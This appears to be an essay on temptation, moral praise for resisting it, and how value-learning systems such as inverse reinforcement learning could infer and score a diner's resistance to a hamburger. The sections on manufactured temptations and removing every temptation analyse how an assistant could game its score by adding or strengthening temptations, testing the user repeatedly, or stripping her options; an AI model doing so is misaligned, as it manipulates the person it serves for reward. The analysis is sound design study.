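Long's imagined man with the urge to torture people illustrates this objection, though Long uses him to make a point about character. The man exercises his will every hour of the day, probably more than anyone we know, but nobody would wish his life on a friend. A perfectionist can answer that a good life exercises many capacities and that the man's constant struggle leaves little room for capacities other than his will. This is plausible, but it implies that the struggle makes his life worse.

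### How observers judge temptation

In *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak*, Starmans and Bloom (2016) told participants about two children who did the same good thing, such as keeping a promise to clean up their toys. One of the two had been tempted to go out and play instead. Across four studies, children aged 3 to 8 thought the untempted child was morally better, while adults favoured the tempted one.

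In the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, Starmans says that a desire to act immorally can sometimes make a good action seem especially moral. She suggests in Medical Xpress (2016) that young children may not often want both to be good and to be bad at the same time. People may come to admire willpower as they experience such conflicts.

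In *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, Zhao and Kushnir (2022) suspected that people were praising sacrifice more than inner conflict. They rewrote some of the stories so that nobody explicitly wanted to do the right thing. In one, two girls each help their brother look for a ball, but only one of them has to give up playing outside. Participants said which girl deserved a prize and which was nicer.

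In the first study, with 112 children and 92 adults, adults chose the girl who gave something up 75% of the time. Children aged 8 and 9 chose her 71% of the time, those aged 6 and 7 chose her 45% of the time, and those aged 4 and 5 chose her 27% of the time. The second study, with 72 younger children and 101 adults, added stories with a physical cost, such as climbing the stairs to fetch the ball. Six- and seven-year-olds favoured the girl who climbed the stairs 70% of the time, but they split almost evenly when the cost was giving up something fun.

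Adults gave the prize to the character they thought had less desire to do the right thing. In the first study, they rated her moral desire at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.42 for the character who gave up nothing. When children in that study explained why they had chosen the character who gave something up, they mentioned what she gave up in 49% of their explanations and an inner conflict in only 2%. These observers seem to have admired her for what she gave up.

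In other research, adults preferred the person who wasn't tempted. McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Most people do not “value the struggle”*, described pairs of people such as Gabriella and Katy, who each find a wallet and return it. Gabriella wants to steal the cash but overcomes the temptation, while Katy doesn't want to steal it. To give the opposite view a fair chance, the researchers based their stories on scenarios invented by other people, who thought the tempted person in them would be *more* virtuous.

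Of 350 adults who judged ten such stories, on average 72% still favoured the untempted person when they had to say who was "more good", and 75% did when they rated who was more virtuous on a nine-point scale. In a second study, 225 adults judged 20 stories, with temptations ranging from shooting someone to taking several slices of wedding cake. The untempted person was favoured by 78% when giving in would have harmed a stranger and by 81% when it would have harmed a friend or sibling. There was no story in which most people favoured the tempted person. But the average preference was modest, about one point from the middle of the nine-point scale.

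### Why the findings differ

Part of the explanation is what the person is tempted to do. *Discipline and desire* (Berman and Small, 2018) found that people look for different qualities in different kinds of virtuous behaviour. They credit someone who skips dessert with willpower, so they think better of that person for having overcome temptation. But they value purity in a faithful spouse, and think less of one who was tempted.

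*Temptation and Virtue*, a 2025 working paper by Mazzuchi and colleagues, tests this explanation against several others. In non-moral scenarios, the temptation was harmless in itself, such as watching football when one should be writing a job application. In moral scenarios, giving in was wrong, as with smoking at an asthmatic boy's birthday party. The table shows how many participants, on average, rated one person higher than the other for acting well. The rest rated them equally.

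| Scenarios | Participants | Rated the untempted person higher | Rated the tempted person higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1:** moral | 141 | 49% | 29% |
| **Study 2:** non-moral, about adults | 93 | 5% | 75% |
| **Study 2:** non-moral, about children | 93 | 8% | 80% |
| **Study 3:** non-moral, untempted person dislikes the activity | 328 | 18% | 63% |
| **Study 3:** non-moral, untempted person just doesn't want to do it | 328 | 20% | 53% |
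| **Study 4:** moral, after all the non-moral ones | 106 | 54% | 23% |
| **Study 4:** non-moral, before any moral ones | 106 | 22% | 56% |
| **Study 4:** moral, in other orders | 204 | 50% | 20% |
| **Study 4:** non-moral, in other orders | 204 | 23% | 33% |

The effect of temptation was the same whether the characters were children or adults, so Starmans and Bloom's use of child characters probably doesn't explain their result. Their description of the untempted child matters more, because it said that she disliked playing outside, not merely that she had no desire to go out. McManus and colleagues suspected that this made her seem odd or less warm. Mazzuchi and colleagues suggest that she also seemed to do the right thing by default. In Study 3, the tempted person received about 0.9 points more praise on a seven-point scale when the story said that the other person disliked the activity,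 and about 0.5 points more when it didn't.

This fits Long's point about hypothetical temptation. If a woman hates hamburgers, observers can't tell from her lunch order whether she could have refused one that tempted her. They have more reason to think well of her if she likes hamburgers and still isn't tempted.

In Study 4, the preference for the tempted person in non-moral scenarios depended on the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question. It appeared only among people who judged all the non-moral scenarios first. Those who saw moral scenarios first, or a mixture of both, gave tempted and untempted people about the same praise on average. When Mazzuchi and colleagues asked which person had acted more morally, participants leaned slightly towards the untempted person even in non-moral scenarios. So people may think that a tempted person deserves at least as much praise for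 refusing as an untempted one, without thinking that she acted as morally. Schuster similarly says that the honest poor man may deserve more praise, because honesty is harder to acquire in his position or because he needs more encouragement, but that this doesn't make him more honest.

All of these differences are small compared with the effect of what people do. In Study 1, observers rated conflicted people almost 3 points lower on a seven-point scale when they chose the bad action instead of the good one. Among people who chose well, those who felt no conflict scored only about 0.1 points higher than those who did, a difference that could have been due to chance.

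If she avoids meat for her health, these findings suggest that people would give her at least as much credit for resisting a craving as for not having one. If she thinks that eating animals is seriously wrong, people who agree with her may be less impressed if she craved a hamburger. This is a prediction, since no participants in these studies judged that exact pair of cases.

### What praise is evidence of

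Observers seem to use temptation as a clue to character. McManus and colleagues suggest that a person who is tempted to steal reveals a motive they might act on next time. They describe an experiment by Critcher and colleagues in which people thought less of someone who returned a lost wallet only after deliberating. In another, by Bigman and Tamir, people thought more of a man who got off a bus and ran after a woman to return her wallet than of one who could simply hand it to her. Both men wanted to return the wallet, but running after her suggested that the first man cared a great deal about doing so. Like Foot, these observers seem to separate difficulty in the circumstances from difficulty in the person's own motives.

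Praise might also be a way of encouraging people to improve. If so, those who believe that people can change their moral character should be especially keen to praise someone who overcomes temptation. Mazzuchi and colleagues expected this but found that people who believed more strongly in moral growth leaned slightly more towards the untempted person (a correlation of −0.15).

These judgements don't show whether resisting was good for the person who resisted. The experimenters asked who was more virtuous, more moral, nicer, or more deserving of praise or a prize, not who was better off. In Zhao and Kushnir's stories, observers seem to have praised a girl because she gave something up to help her brother. They were therefore assuming that she lost out, though they may have been thinking of the fun she missed and not of any strain in giving it up. It would be strange to treat their admiration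 as evidence that the sacrifice was good for her.

The observers were also comparing two people, whereas the welfare question is whether the same woman's lunch is better for her with or without a craving. An observer could praise the woman who resists a hamburger more than the one who doesn't want it, and still choose a vegetarian restaurant for a friend who craves meat, to spare her the temptation. To learn what observers think about the woman's welfare, researchers would have to ask them which lunch they would want for her, or for themselves.

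People may also judge their own temptations differently from other people's. McManus and colleagues studied only judgements of others, and they told participants exactly what each character was thinking, which observers rarely know in everyday life. They suggest that people may blame their own temptations on the situation but see other people's as signs of bad character. For example, a man might be proud of turning down an affair because it was hard, while his wife, if she found out, would wish he had found it easy.

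## What can a value learner infer from seeing someone resist?

A value learner that watches the diner order lunch for a month has only a record of menus and orders. It must infer what she values from these, without observing *u*, *v* or her strain. A common method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and a system learns by trial and error to earn a high total. The inverse method assumes some model of how people choose and looks for the reward function that would best explain what they did.

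Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists separately developed nearly the same mathematics for inferring preferences from choices. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The method assumes that people's choices mostly serve their preferences, which is more plausible for a commuter picking a road than for someone who craves a hamburger.

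### The noisy-choice rule

People don't choose the same thing every time, so most systems assume that they choose noisily. If *R*(*x*) is the reward of option *x*, the usual rule gives the probability that a person picks it from menu *A* as

$$P(x \mid A) = \frac{e^{\beta R(x)}}{\sum_{y \in A} e^{\beta R(y)}}$$

β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are *e* raised to the product of β and its advantage. If β is 1, each extra point of advantage multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

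| What the diner chooses by | Advantage of the vegetarian dish | Odds of ordering it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* + *v* | 11 − 8 = 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.953 |
| *u* alone | 10 − 4 = 6 | 403 to 1 | 0.998 |

Suppose she chooses by *u* + *v*, with this noise added. A learner that ignores temptation sees her order the vegetarian dish at about 95.3% of lunches and infers that the dish is better for her than the hamburger by 3. The true gap in commitment utility is 6. The learner underestimates it because it counts the hamburger's greater temptation as part of how good the hamburger is for her.

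The number 3 depends on setting β to 1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that rescaling the rewards can leave behaviour the same if the noise changes to match. For example, a gap of 6 with a β of 0.5 also gives a probability of 0.953. If the learner only had to rank these two dishes, halving the gap would do no harm.

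It does harm once there is a third dish. Suppose the restaurant adds a soup with a commitment utility of 7 and a temptation utility of 1. Its total is 8, the same as the hamburger's, so when the vegetarian dish has run out she orders each half the time. The learner concludes that the soup and the hamburger are equally good for her, although on her considered view the soup is better by 3. Rescaling the utilities cannot correct this, and a learner ordering for her would have no reason to choose the soup over the hamburger.

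The learner also needs to observe many lunches to learn even this much. Twenty vegetarian orders in a row favour a gap of 6 over a gap of 3 by only about 2.5 to 1, while a single hamburger favours the gap of 3 by about 19 to 1. The learner therefore gets most of its information about temptation from the rare days when she gives in, and learns very little if she never does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related result about people who are still learning to choose well. An observer that knows only that their choices approach the best available over time can in general infer which action they prefer in each situation, but nothing else about their preferences.

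### Three diners with the same orders

Even with unlimited data on her orders, the learner couldn't tell how resisting affects her. She could be like Nora, who isn't tempted; Stella, who resists and suffers for it; or Gloria, who resists and is glad to. As before, *k* is the worth of resisting.

| Diner | *u* of the dish | *u* of the hamburger | Self-control cost | *k* | Advantage of the dish when she orders | Effect of the hamburger on a lunch where she refuses it |
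|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stella | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Gloria | 10 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 3 | +2 |

All three order the vegetarian dish with probability 0.953, so a value learner couldn't tell them apart from their orders, even after seeing ten thousand. Yet Stella would be better off if the hamburger were unavailable, Gloria would be worse off, and Nora wouldn't care.

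Stella's orders don't reveal her loss because, under the noisy-choice rule, the odds depend only on the gap in value between the dishes. With both dishes on the menu, Gul and Pesendorfer's formula subtracts 4 whichever one she orders, so the gap stays at 3 and the odds stay at 20 to 1.

### Telling a value from a bias

The same difficulty arises with other kinds of bias. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who tries several options, learns from the results and sometimes misperceives them. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a customer recognizes every good meal but mistakes 40% of the bad ones for good. She will behave exactly like a customer who judges every meal correctly at a restaurant that serves good meals 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only her choices, and not the meals,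 can do no better than guess which case is true, however long she keeps eating there.

Intervening sometimes helps. If the customer discounts bad meals *because* she already thinks highly of the restaurant, an observer can test for this bias by arranging a run of bad meals, after which an unbiased customer will probably leave and a biased one will probably stay. This test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on her beliefs. These results concern misperceived outcomes, and the diner may perceive the hamburger accurately. But they suggest that a learner might have to change the diner's menu to find out about temptation, instead of just watching her.

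Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove an older and more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, her behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

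In the lunch example, the learner can infer at most the totals, 11 for the vegetarian dish and 8 for the hamburger. It may split the 11 into a commitment utility of 10 and a temptation utility of 1, and the 8 into 4 and 4. But the totals would be the same if the vegetarian dish had a commitment utility of 1 and a temptation utility of 10, with the hamburger's split unchanged. If this second split is correct, she would be better off with the hamburger, but a compulsive habit of restraint keeps her from ordering it, as it does for the people in Bénabou and Tirole's model who treat every choice as a test of will. A learner that assumed the first split would then mistake a failure for a success.

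Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't identify the sensible split by choosing the simplest explanation. Two of the simplest are that she values nothing and just behaves this way, and that she values doing exactly what she does. Both take hardly longer to describe than the behaviour itself. For every sensible explanation, there is also one about as simple in which she wants the opposite of what we think and reliably acts against her own wants. A system that acts on one of these explanations can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

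"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't deduce from observation alone. One such assumption is that what a person says she wants when she isn't hungry counts for more than what she grabs when she is. Most people would accept that, and the paper's theorem is no reason to doubt it, but someone has to build it into the learner.

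### Models that allow for temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to build in such assumptions, and it used an example close to this one. It simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. These people discount hyperbolically, meaning a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that, so they can prefer a nearby doughnut to a better meal further on. "Naive" walkers don't foresee this and take the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe, ending up in the Donut Store on the way, while "sophisticated" walkers take a longer route to avoid the temptation.

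Evans and colleagues' program allowed for temptation. Given data on someone who ate at the Donut Store twice and reached the cafe once, by the long route, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe. A program that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three trips, 54% said she preferred the cafe. These margins are narrow, but they probably should be with only three observations.

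The model handles giving in to temptation and avoiding it better than resisting it, because it has no term for the strain of walking past a doughnut. In the model, someone who prefers the cafe strongly enough walks past without strain, so the program would treat Stella's refusals just like Nora's.

Knowing that people discount in this way doesn't guarantee that a learner can recover their values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person for whom buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, working out has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards is 30. Each reward is divided by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before she joins, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, working out is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she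 doesn't do it. Skalse and Abate prove that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about such people's rewards to identify the best course of action for them. Economists face a milder version of the problem. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that, under their assumptions, choices usually determine how strongly a person favours the present, but that the strength of this preference is hard to estimate precisely.

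A change of mind isn't always a sign of temptation. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests judging by someone's earlier preferences if she has given in to temptation, and by her later ones if her circumstances have changed, such as through illness or parenthood. If the diner planned to eat vegetables and then ordered a hamburger, the record of her choices looks the same whether she gave in or had just learned she was anaemic.

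A current proposal is to trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the human ratings that companies use to train language models. A second language model estimates the probability that a bias produced each rating, and the system lowers β for the suspect ones so that they hardly affect what it learns. Horter and colleagues report that this works even when biased ratings outnumber sound ones three to one.

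Applied to lunch, the method would discount the days when she orders the hamburger and move the inferred gap up from 3 towards 6. It could also overshoot, because if the system ignored every hamburger order, only vegetarian orders would remain, and those put no upper limit on the gap. Horter and colleagues could check their method against test questions with known answers. Nobody has such answers for lunch orders, so whoever decides which orders are suspect supplies the normative assumption. The method also adjusts only how much the learner trusts each choice, so it leaves out how the choice felt to make.

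Rawat and Rust write that there is "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people who aren't fully rational.

### What else was on the menu?

A learner can infer preferences from someone passing up an option only if that person was aware of it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In one example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, but the shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

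In one of their simulations, a person considers only routes that end at a goal, so she walks a long way through lava. Another route avoids the lava altogether, but it never occurs to her. The robot assumes that she thought of it and turned it down, and ends up badly mistaken about what she wants. Some kinds of mistake about which options a person considered make no difference on average, while the worst can lead the robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

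A learner that works from a printed menu could easily make this mistake at lunch. If the kitchen had run out of hamburgers, or they were listed on a board behind the diner where she couldn't see it, the learner would wrongly record that she had resisted one. It could also miss real resistance if a colleague offered her half of his hamburger and she declined.

Freedman and colleagues assume that an option has the same reward whatever else was available, so the menu affects only how much a choice reveals. But for Stella, the menu also affects what the choice is worth. A learner that scores only dishes can't represent this effect, however much data it has, so it treats her loss and Gloria's gain as zero. To represent them, it would have to score each dish together with the menu it was ordered from. It couldn't learn those scores from orders, because adding or subtracting the same amount for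 every dish on a menu doesn't change which one someone orders.

### Choices between menus

The learner can infer more from where she books. Ignoring occasional noisy orders, Stella values the vegetarian restaurant at 10 and the one with both dishes at 7, so she books the vegetarian one. Gloria values them at 10 and 12, so she books the one with both dishes. Nora has no preference between them. The learner can also use bookings to detect the reversed split, in which the vegetarian dish is the temptation, because a woman with that split would book a restaurant that served only hamburgers.

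This works only if her bookings reflect her considered view, which is again an assumption. A booking is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. She may also prefer the shorter menu because she expects to give in now and then, or because she wants to avoid regret. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) describes models in which an inferior option makes a menu worse because the person might later wish she had chosen it. It recommends combining choices between menus with choices from them, which together determine more of the model than either does alone.

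*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) also analyses a practical problem. Comparing choices from different menus assumes that the people facing each menu are alike, as if the menus had been assigned at random, but the diner picks her own restaurant. Suppose she has a craving only on some days, and books the vegetarian restaurant on those days. The learner then sees her at the restaurant with both dishes only when she has no craving. She orders a hamburger there about once in 404 lunches, so the learner concludes that hamburgers hardly tempt her. If it booked her a table there on a day when she had a craving, she would be about 19 times as likely to order a hamburger as it expected.

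The system could avoid this by sometimes choosing the restaurant at random. It would then learn about her cravings by exposing her to them.

### Hesitation

How long she takes to order is easy to record. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reviews evidence that people decide more slowly when their preference is weaker. The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a running total of evidence drifts towards the better option but also varies randomly. The person chooses when the total reaches one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this model to show that response times can reveal differences between people that their choices alone do not.

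In that paper's version, an option with an advantage of *d* has the same chance of winning as under the noisy-choice rule with a β of 1, and the average time to decide works out as

$$E[T] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}$$

In the model's units, the average decision time is 0.151 for an advantage of 3 and 0.083 for an advantage of 6, so a diner with the smaller advantage takes nearly twice as long to choose. Decision times are useful when the diner almost never gives in, because the learner gets a measurement at every lunch instead of only when the diner orders a hamburger.

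But hesitation shows only how close the decision was, not why it was close. Nora, Stella and Gloria all have an advantage of 3, so in this model they take equally long on average. Nora hesitates because she quite likes both dishes. Someone with a firm rule against hamburgers might order in two seconds and still regret her choice throughout the meal.

### Requests to remove an option

If the diner asks an ordering app to hide the hamburgers, she has told the system which option she considers the problem. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an article on recommender systems, cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. The three researchers took the results as clear evidence of self-control problems.

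A request like this makes it unlikely that she is Gloria, and it counts against the idea that her restraint is the compulsion. It doesn't show whether she wants to avoid the strain or the risk of giving in, and she might simply dislike pictures of meat. If the system suspects that she is unsure what she wants rather than tempted, it can move both options further into the future, a test that *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes. If she picks the vegetarian dish for next Friday but wants a hamburger when Friday comes, she fits the pattern of temptation.

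Silence is harder to interpret, because a diner who never asks the app to hide anything may be content or may not think the effort worthwhile. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose rational side decides whether to open something and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. The algorithm is designed to maximize engagement, so it responds to long visits to tempting material by offering more. The user can correct it by refusing to engage, but this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, makes correcting it much easier.

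The app's design matters too. If it has a button for hiding the hamburgers but none for keeping them as a challenge, Stella can tell the system what she wants and Gloria can't.

### Asking her

*Recommended Selves* refers to Sen's argument from the 1970s that inferring people's preferences takes introspection and discussion as well as watching what they choose. A system could ask the diner how she feels while she is deciding. Her answer would help distinguish Nora, who feels no pull, from the other two. It may not distinguish Stella from Gloria, since both can find the struggle unpleasant at the time. The difference might appear only afterwards, if Gloria is pleased that she had something to refuse and Stella is relieved that it's over. Even then, Gloria's pleasure could come from having eaten well or from being asked how she feels.

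Neither report is in the same units as *u* and *v*. If Stella rates her discomfort at 6 out of 10, the learner still needs to know what she would give up to avoid it.

A more direct method is to ask what she endorses on reflection. At a calm moment, the system could ask whether she would rather have had the same lunch without the craving. Her answer distinguishes Stella from Gloria better than anything she orders. If the system asked only whether they were glad they resisted, both women would probably say yes, because both prefer resisting to giving in.

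Some systems already collect judgements like this. *Compass* (2026) presents a browser extension that prompts people, as they scroll through short videos, to reflect on what they want to see. It then sends the recommendation algorithm simulated viewing behaviour that fits their answers, because their actual viewing would otherwise shift the recommendations away from what they said they wanted.

A person may not have a settled view for the system to discover, though, and questions can unsettle whatever view she has. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a randomized trial in which an AI agent guided people's reflections on their plans. Participants who received the most requests from the agent ended the study with the most doubts. That could be because people hold a choice less firmly when someone talks them into it, as one theory of motivation predicts, or because the agent made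 more requests of people who already had doubts. If the requests caused the doubts, a system that asked the diner every day whether she really valued refusing hamburgers could record uncertainty that it had produced.

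## How should a value learner score an act of successful resistance?

No matter how much a value learner knows about the diner, it still needs a rule for scoring a lunch where she craved the hamburger but ordered the vegetarian dish. Each of the five rules below starts from the dish's commitment utility of 10.

| Rule | Score for the lunch | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 10 − 3 = 7 | Her choices set the standard of welfare, and she would pay to avoid the hamburger |
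| Discomfort | 10 − *d* | Hedonism, or any theory on which feeling bad is bad for her |
| Result only | 10 | Effort is a neutral cost, or a signal of losses already in the score |
| Credit | 7 + *k* | Perfectionism, if exercising the will against opposition is good for her |
| Endorsement | Depends on her | Theories that look to what she would want after informed and calm consideration |

The full-cost rule follows Gul and Pesendorfer. But if the learner inferred the cost of 3 from her restaurant bookings, part of it may reflect her fear of giving in. In that case, a score of 7 would be too low for a day when she resists.

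In the discomfort rule, *d* is the most she would pay for the pill that removes only the unpleasant feeling. If that is 0.5, the lunch scores 9.5, and no loss is counted twice. A hedonist could accept the rule as long as the score also included any pride she felt afterwards.

The result-only rule also suits a desire theorist if the diner doesn't care about the strain either way. But it is hard to defend if the diner is miserable for ten minutes, because strain can be unpleasant even if it is a signal.

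The credit rule depends on the perfectionist premise that opposition makes acting on her judgement better *for her*. It also requires a value for *k*, which nobody has measured.

The endorsement rule can produce any of the other scores. The three diners ordered the same lunch, but Stella would score hers 7, Nora 10 and Gloria 12. A hedonist could object that Gloria may endorse a struggle that does her no good, but might still use this rule in practice, since Gloria probably knows more about how her lunches feel than an assistant does.

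### What an assistant would do under each rule

Suppose an assistant can take the hamburger off her menu, but doing so lowers the score of her lunch by *c*, perhaps because she has to walk further or eat at a more expensive restaurant. Her lunch is then worth 10 − *c*, so the assistant removes the hamburger whenever 10 − *c* is more than the score for refusing it.

| Rule | Removes the hamburger if | At a price of 1 |
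|---|---|---|
| Full cost | *c* is below 3 | Removes it |
| Discomfort | *c* is below *d* | Leaves it, if *d* is 0.5 |
| Result only | Never | Leaves it |
| Credit | *c* is below 3 − *k* | Removes it only if *k* is below 2 |
| Endorsement | *c* is below 3 for Stella; never for Nora or Gloria | Removes it only for Stella |

These differences matter mainly before lunch. Once she can order the hamburger, with these numbers refusing it scores at least 7 under every rule and ordering it scores 4. An assistant should therefore help her refuse, whichever rule it follows.

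There is an exception if *k* grows with the difficulty of resisting. If *k* is always twice the self-control cost, her refusal scores 13. Distracting her to bring the cost down to 1 would lower the score to 11, so an assistant trying to maximize the score would do better to let her struggle.

So far, the diner never gives in. If she orders the hamburger 10% of the time, having it on the menu loses her 0.6 on average (a tenth of the difference between 10 and 4). Even the result-only rule then favours removing it at any price below 0.6. Under the credit rule, with a probability *p* of giving in, the assistant wants the hamburger on the menu only if

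$$k > \frac{3(1+p)}{1-p}$$

The threshold is 3 when she always resists, about 3.7 when she gives in 10% of the time, and 9 when she gives in half the time. So the risk of giving in makes the credit rule more cautious, but only slightly for someone who rarely gives in.

### Manufactured temptations

An assistant that follows the credit rule gains by adding temptations whenever *k* is above 3. If *k* is 5, lunch scores 12 with a hamburger on the menu and 10 without one, so the assistant would give up as much as 2 points to get a hamburger onto the menu of a vegetarian restaurant. It could also send her five burger offers during the afternoon. If each refusal took the same effort and earned the same credit, her day would score 10 more, as much as the vegetarian dish itself.

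Letting the credit level off as the temptation gets stronger doesn't help much. Suppose the credit *k* is four times the square root of the self-control cost. After subtracting that cost, a refusal with a cost of 1 adds 3 to the score, one with a cost of 4 adds 4, and one with a cost of 16 adds nothing. The assistant would no longer look for the most tempting hamburger in town, but it would look for as many hamburgers as possible with a self-control cost of 4.

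One remedy is to give no credit for refusing a temptation that the assistant introduced. Each added hamburger then lowers the score by 3 instead of raising it by 2, so the assistant stops making the afternoon offers. But the assistant has to know what would have happened without its involvement. When it must choose between two restaurants, neither is obviously the baseline. It could use the one she would have booked herself, if it can predict that.

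An assistant could also make an existing temptation stronger, for example by booking a table next to the grill. The credit for resistance would therefore have to cover only temptations that would have arisen without the assistant, at the strength they would have had. Gloria might also ask for the restaurant with hamburgers. The assistant would wrongly treat her request as harmful to her unless there were an exception for temptations she requests, but that exception would reward the assistant for talking her into asking.

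Another remedy is to credit a capacity or a way of living instead of each episode. The diner might value being able to refuse a hamburger, or eating by her own judgement, and neither requires daily temptation. Here are invented scores for a month with 20 lunches. A refusal has a self-control cost of 3, *k* is 5 under the credit rule, and the capacity to resist is worth 20 a month. In the middle column of scores, she keeps that capacity only if she refuses at least four hamburgers a month.

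| Lunches with a hamburger on the menu | Credit for each refusal | Credit for a capacity that needs practice | Credit for a capacity that lasts without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 220 |
| One a week (4) | 208 | 208 | 208 |
| Every day (20) | 240 | 160 | 160 |

Under both versions of the capacity credit, an assistant has no reason to tempt her every day. It leaves her about one test a week if the capacity needs practice, and none if it doesn't. Which version to use depends on whether practice strengthens self-control, and the studies of dieters and of trait self-control don't settle that.

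Crediting the capacity for self-control seems to me closer to what people admire than crediting each refusal. Someone who resists one hamburger a week doesn't seem to have a fifth of the self-control of someone who resists five. A learner that credits the capacity can also credit a woman who feels little temptation because she has arranged her life well, and who would get almost nothing if it credited only refusals.

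An assistant can't directly observe whether a person can resist temptation. If its score depends on *evidence* that she can, it can raise the score by testing her repeatedly. The score has to depend on whether she has the capacity, so that a test is worthwhile only when the assistant would learn something useful.

### Removing every temptation

An assistant that gives no credit for resisting can go wrong in the opposite direction. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, a menu is never worth more than its dish with the highest commitment utility offered alone. If removing options carries no penalty, an assistant that follows the full-cost rule can always get the highest score by leaving her with one dish.

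The same reasoning applies outside restaurants. The assistant could hide advertisements, reorder her groceries without the biscuits, and decline an invitation from friends who barbecue. Each step would spare her a little strain, but the score would count the loss of her friends' company only if a designer had thought to include it.

She may also change her mind. If her doctor told her to eat more red meat, she might want the hamburger on reflection, but she would keep ordering the vegetarian dish because nothing else was available. An assistant that looked only at her orders would treat them as confirmation that it had been right.

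Sparing people effort can also leave them less able to manage without help. Liu (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 participants on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI assistance, but without it, those who had used it did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and miss the experience of working through difficulties themselves.

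The result comes from difficult tasks, not temptations, so it may not apply to lunch. Even if it does, the loss could be smaller than the strain avoided. Suppose an assistant spares the diner four struggles a week, and this makes her 10 percentage points more likely to order the hamburger at a fifth lunch, when a colleague books. The extra lapses lose her at most 0.6 a week on average. Avoiding the four struggles is worth 12 under the full-cost rule and 2 under the discomfort rule, if *d* is 0.5. On these numbers, only someone who gives strain no weight would object to the trade. The case against over-removal therefore depends more on mistakes, lost options and her say in the matter than on her will getting weaker.

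Many people want a machine to keep temptations away from them. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes apps that limit screen time as commitment devices, which enforce a person's present goals on a future self she doesn't trust. These tools tend to reduce screen time more when they are stricter or create more friction. Apple's Screen Time, by contrast, lets people easily ignore the limits they set.

A weak limit may not reduce strain much, either. If a person can dismiss it with one tap, she has to resist dismissing it as well as using the app. A strict limit spares her that, but it also binds her when she has a good reason to change her plans. If people can adjust their limits, they may loosen them over time. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), a paper on an AI assistant for keeping to one's intentions in digital life, cites a study in which, according to its title, users weaken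 their behaviour-change regimen over time but expect to strengthen it again soon.

The assistant could let her loosen a limit, but only starting the next day. That keeps her in charge of her lunches while preventing her from changing the limit to satisfy a momentary craving.

### A drinker, a believer and a dieter

The rules are easier to judge when the reasons for abstaining differ. A recovering drinker who wants to stay sober has alcohol at home, and an assistant could help him arrange for a friend to collect the bottles. Suppose a sober evening is worth 10, a relapse is 100 worse, and he has a 2% chance of relapsing on any evening with alcohol in the house. The other numbers are the same as at lunch.

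| Rule | Average score with the bottles at home | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 5.06 | 10 |
| Discomfort (*d* = 0.5) | 7.51 | 10 |
| Result only | 8 | 10 |
| Credit (*k* = 5) | 9.96 | 10 |

The credit rule makes the bottles look almost harmless, so an assistant would leave them if removing them took any trouble at all. But with a 2% risk of relapse each evening, he has about a 45% chance of relapsing at least once in 30 evenings, and the credit for 29 uneventful evenings would hide that danger.

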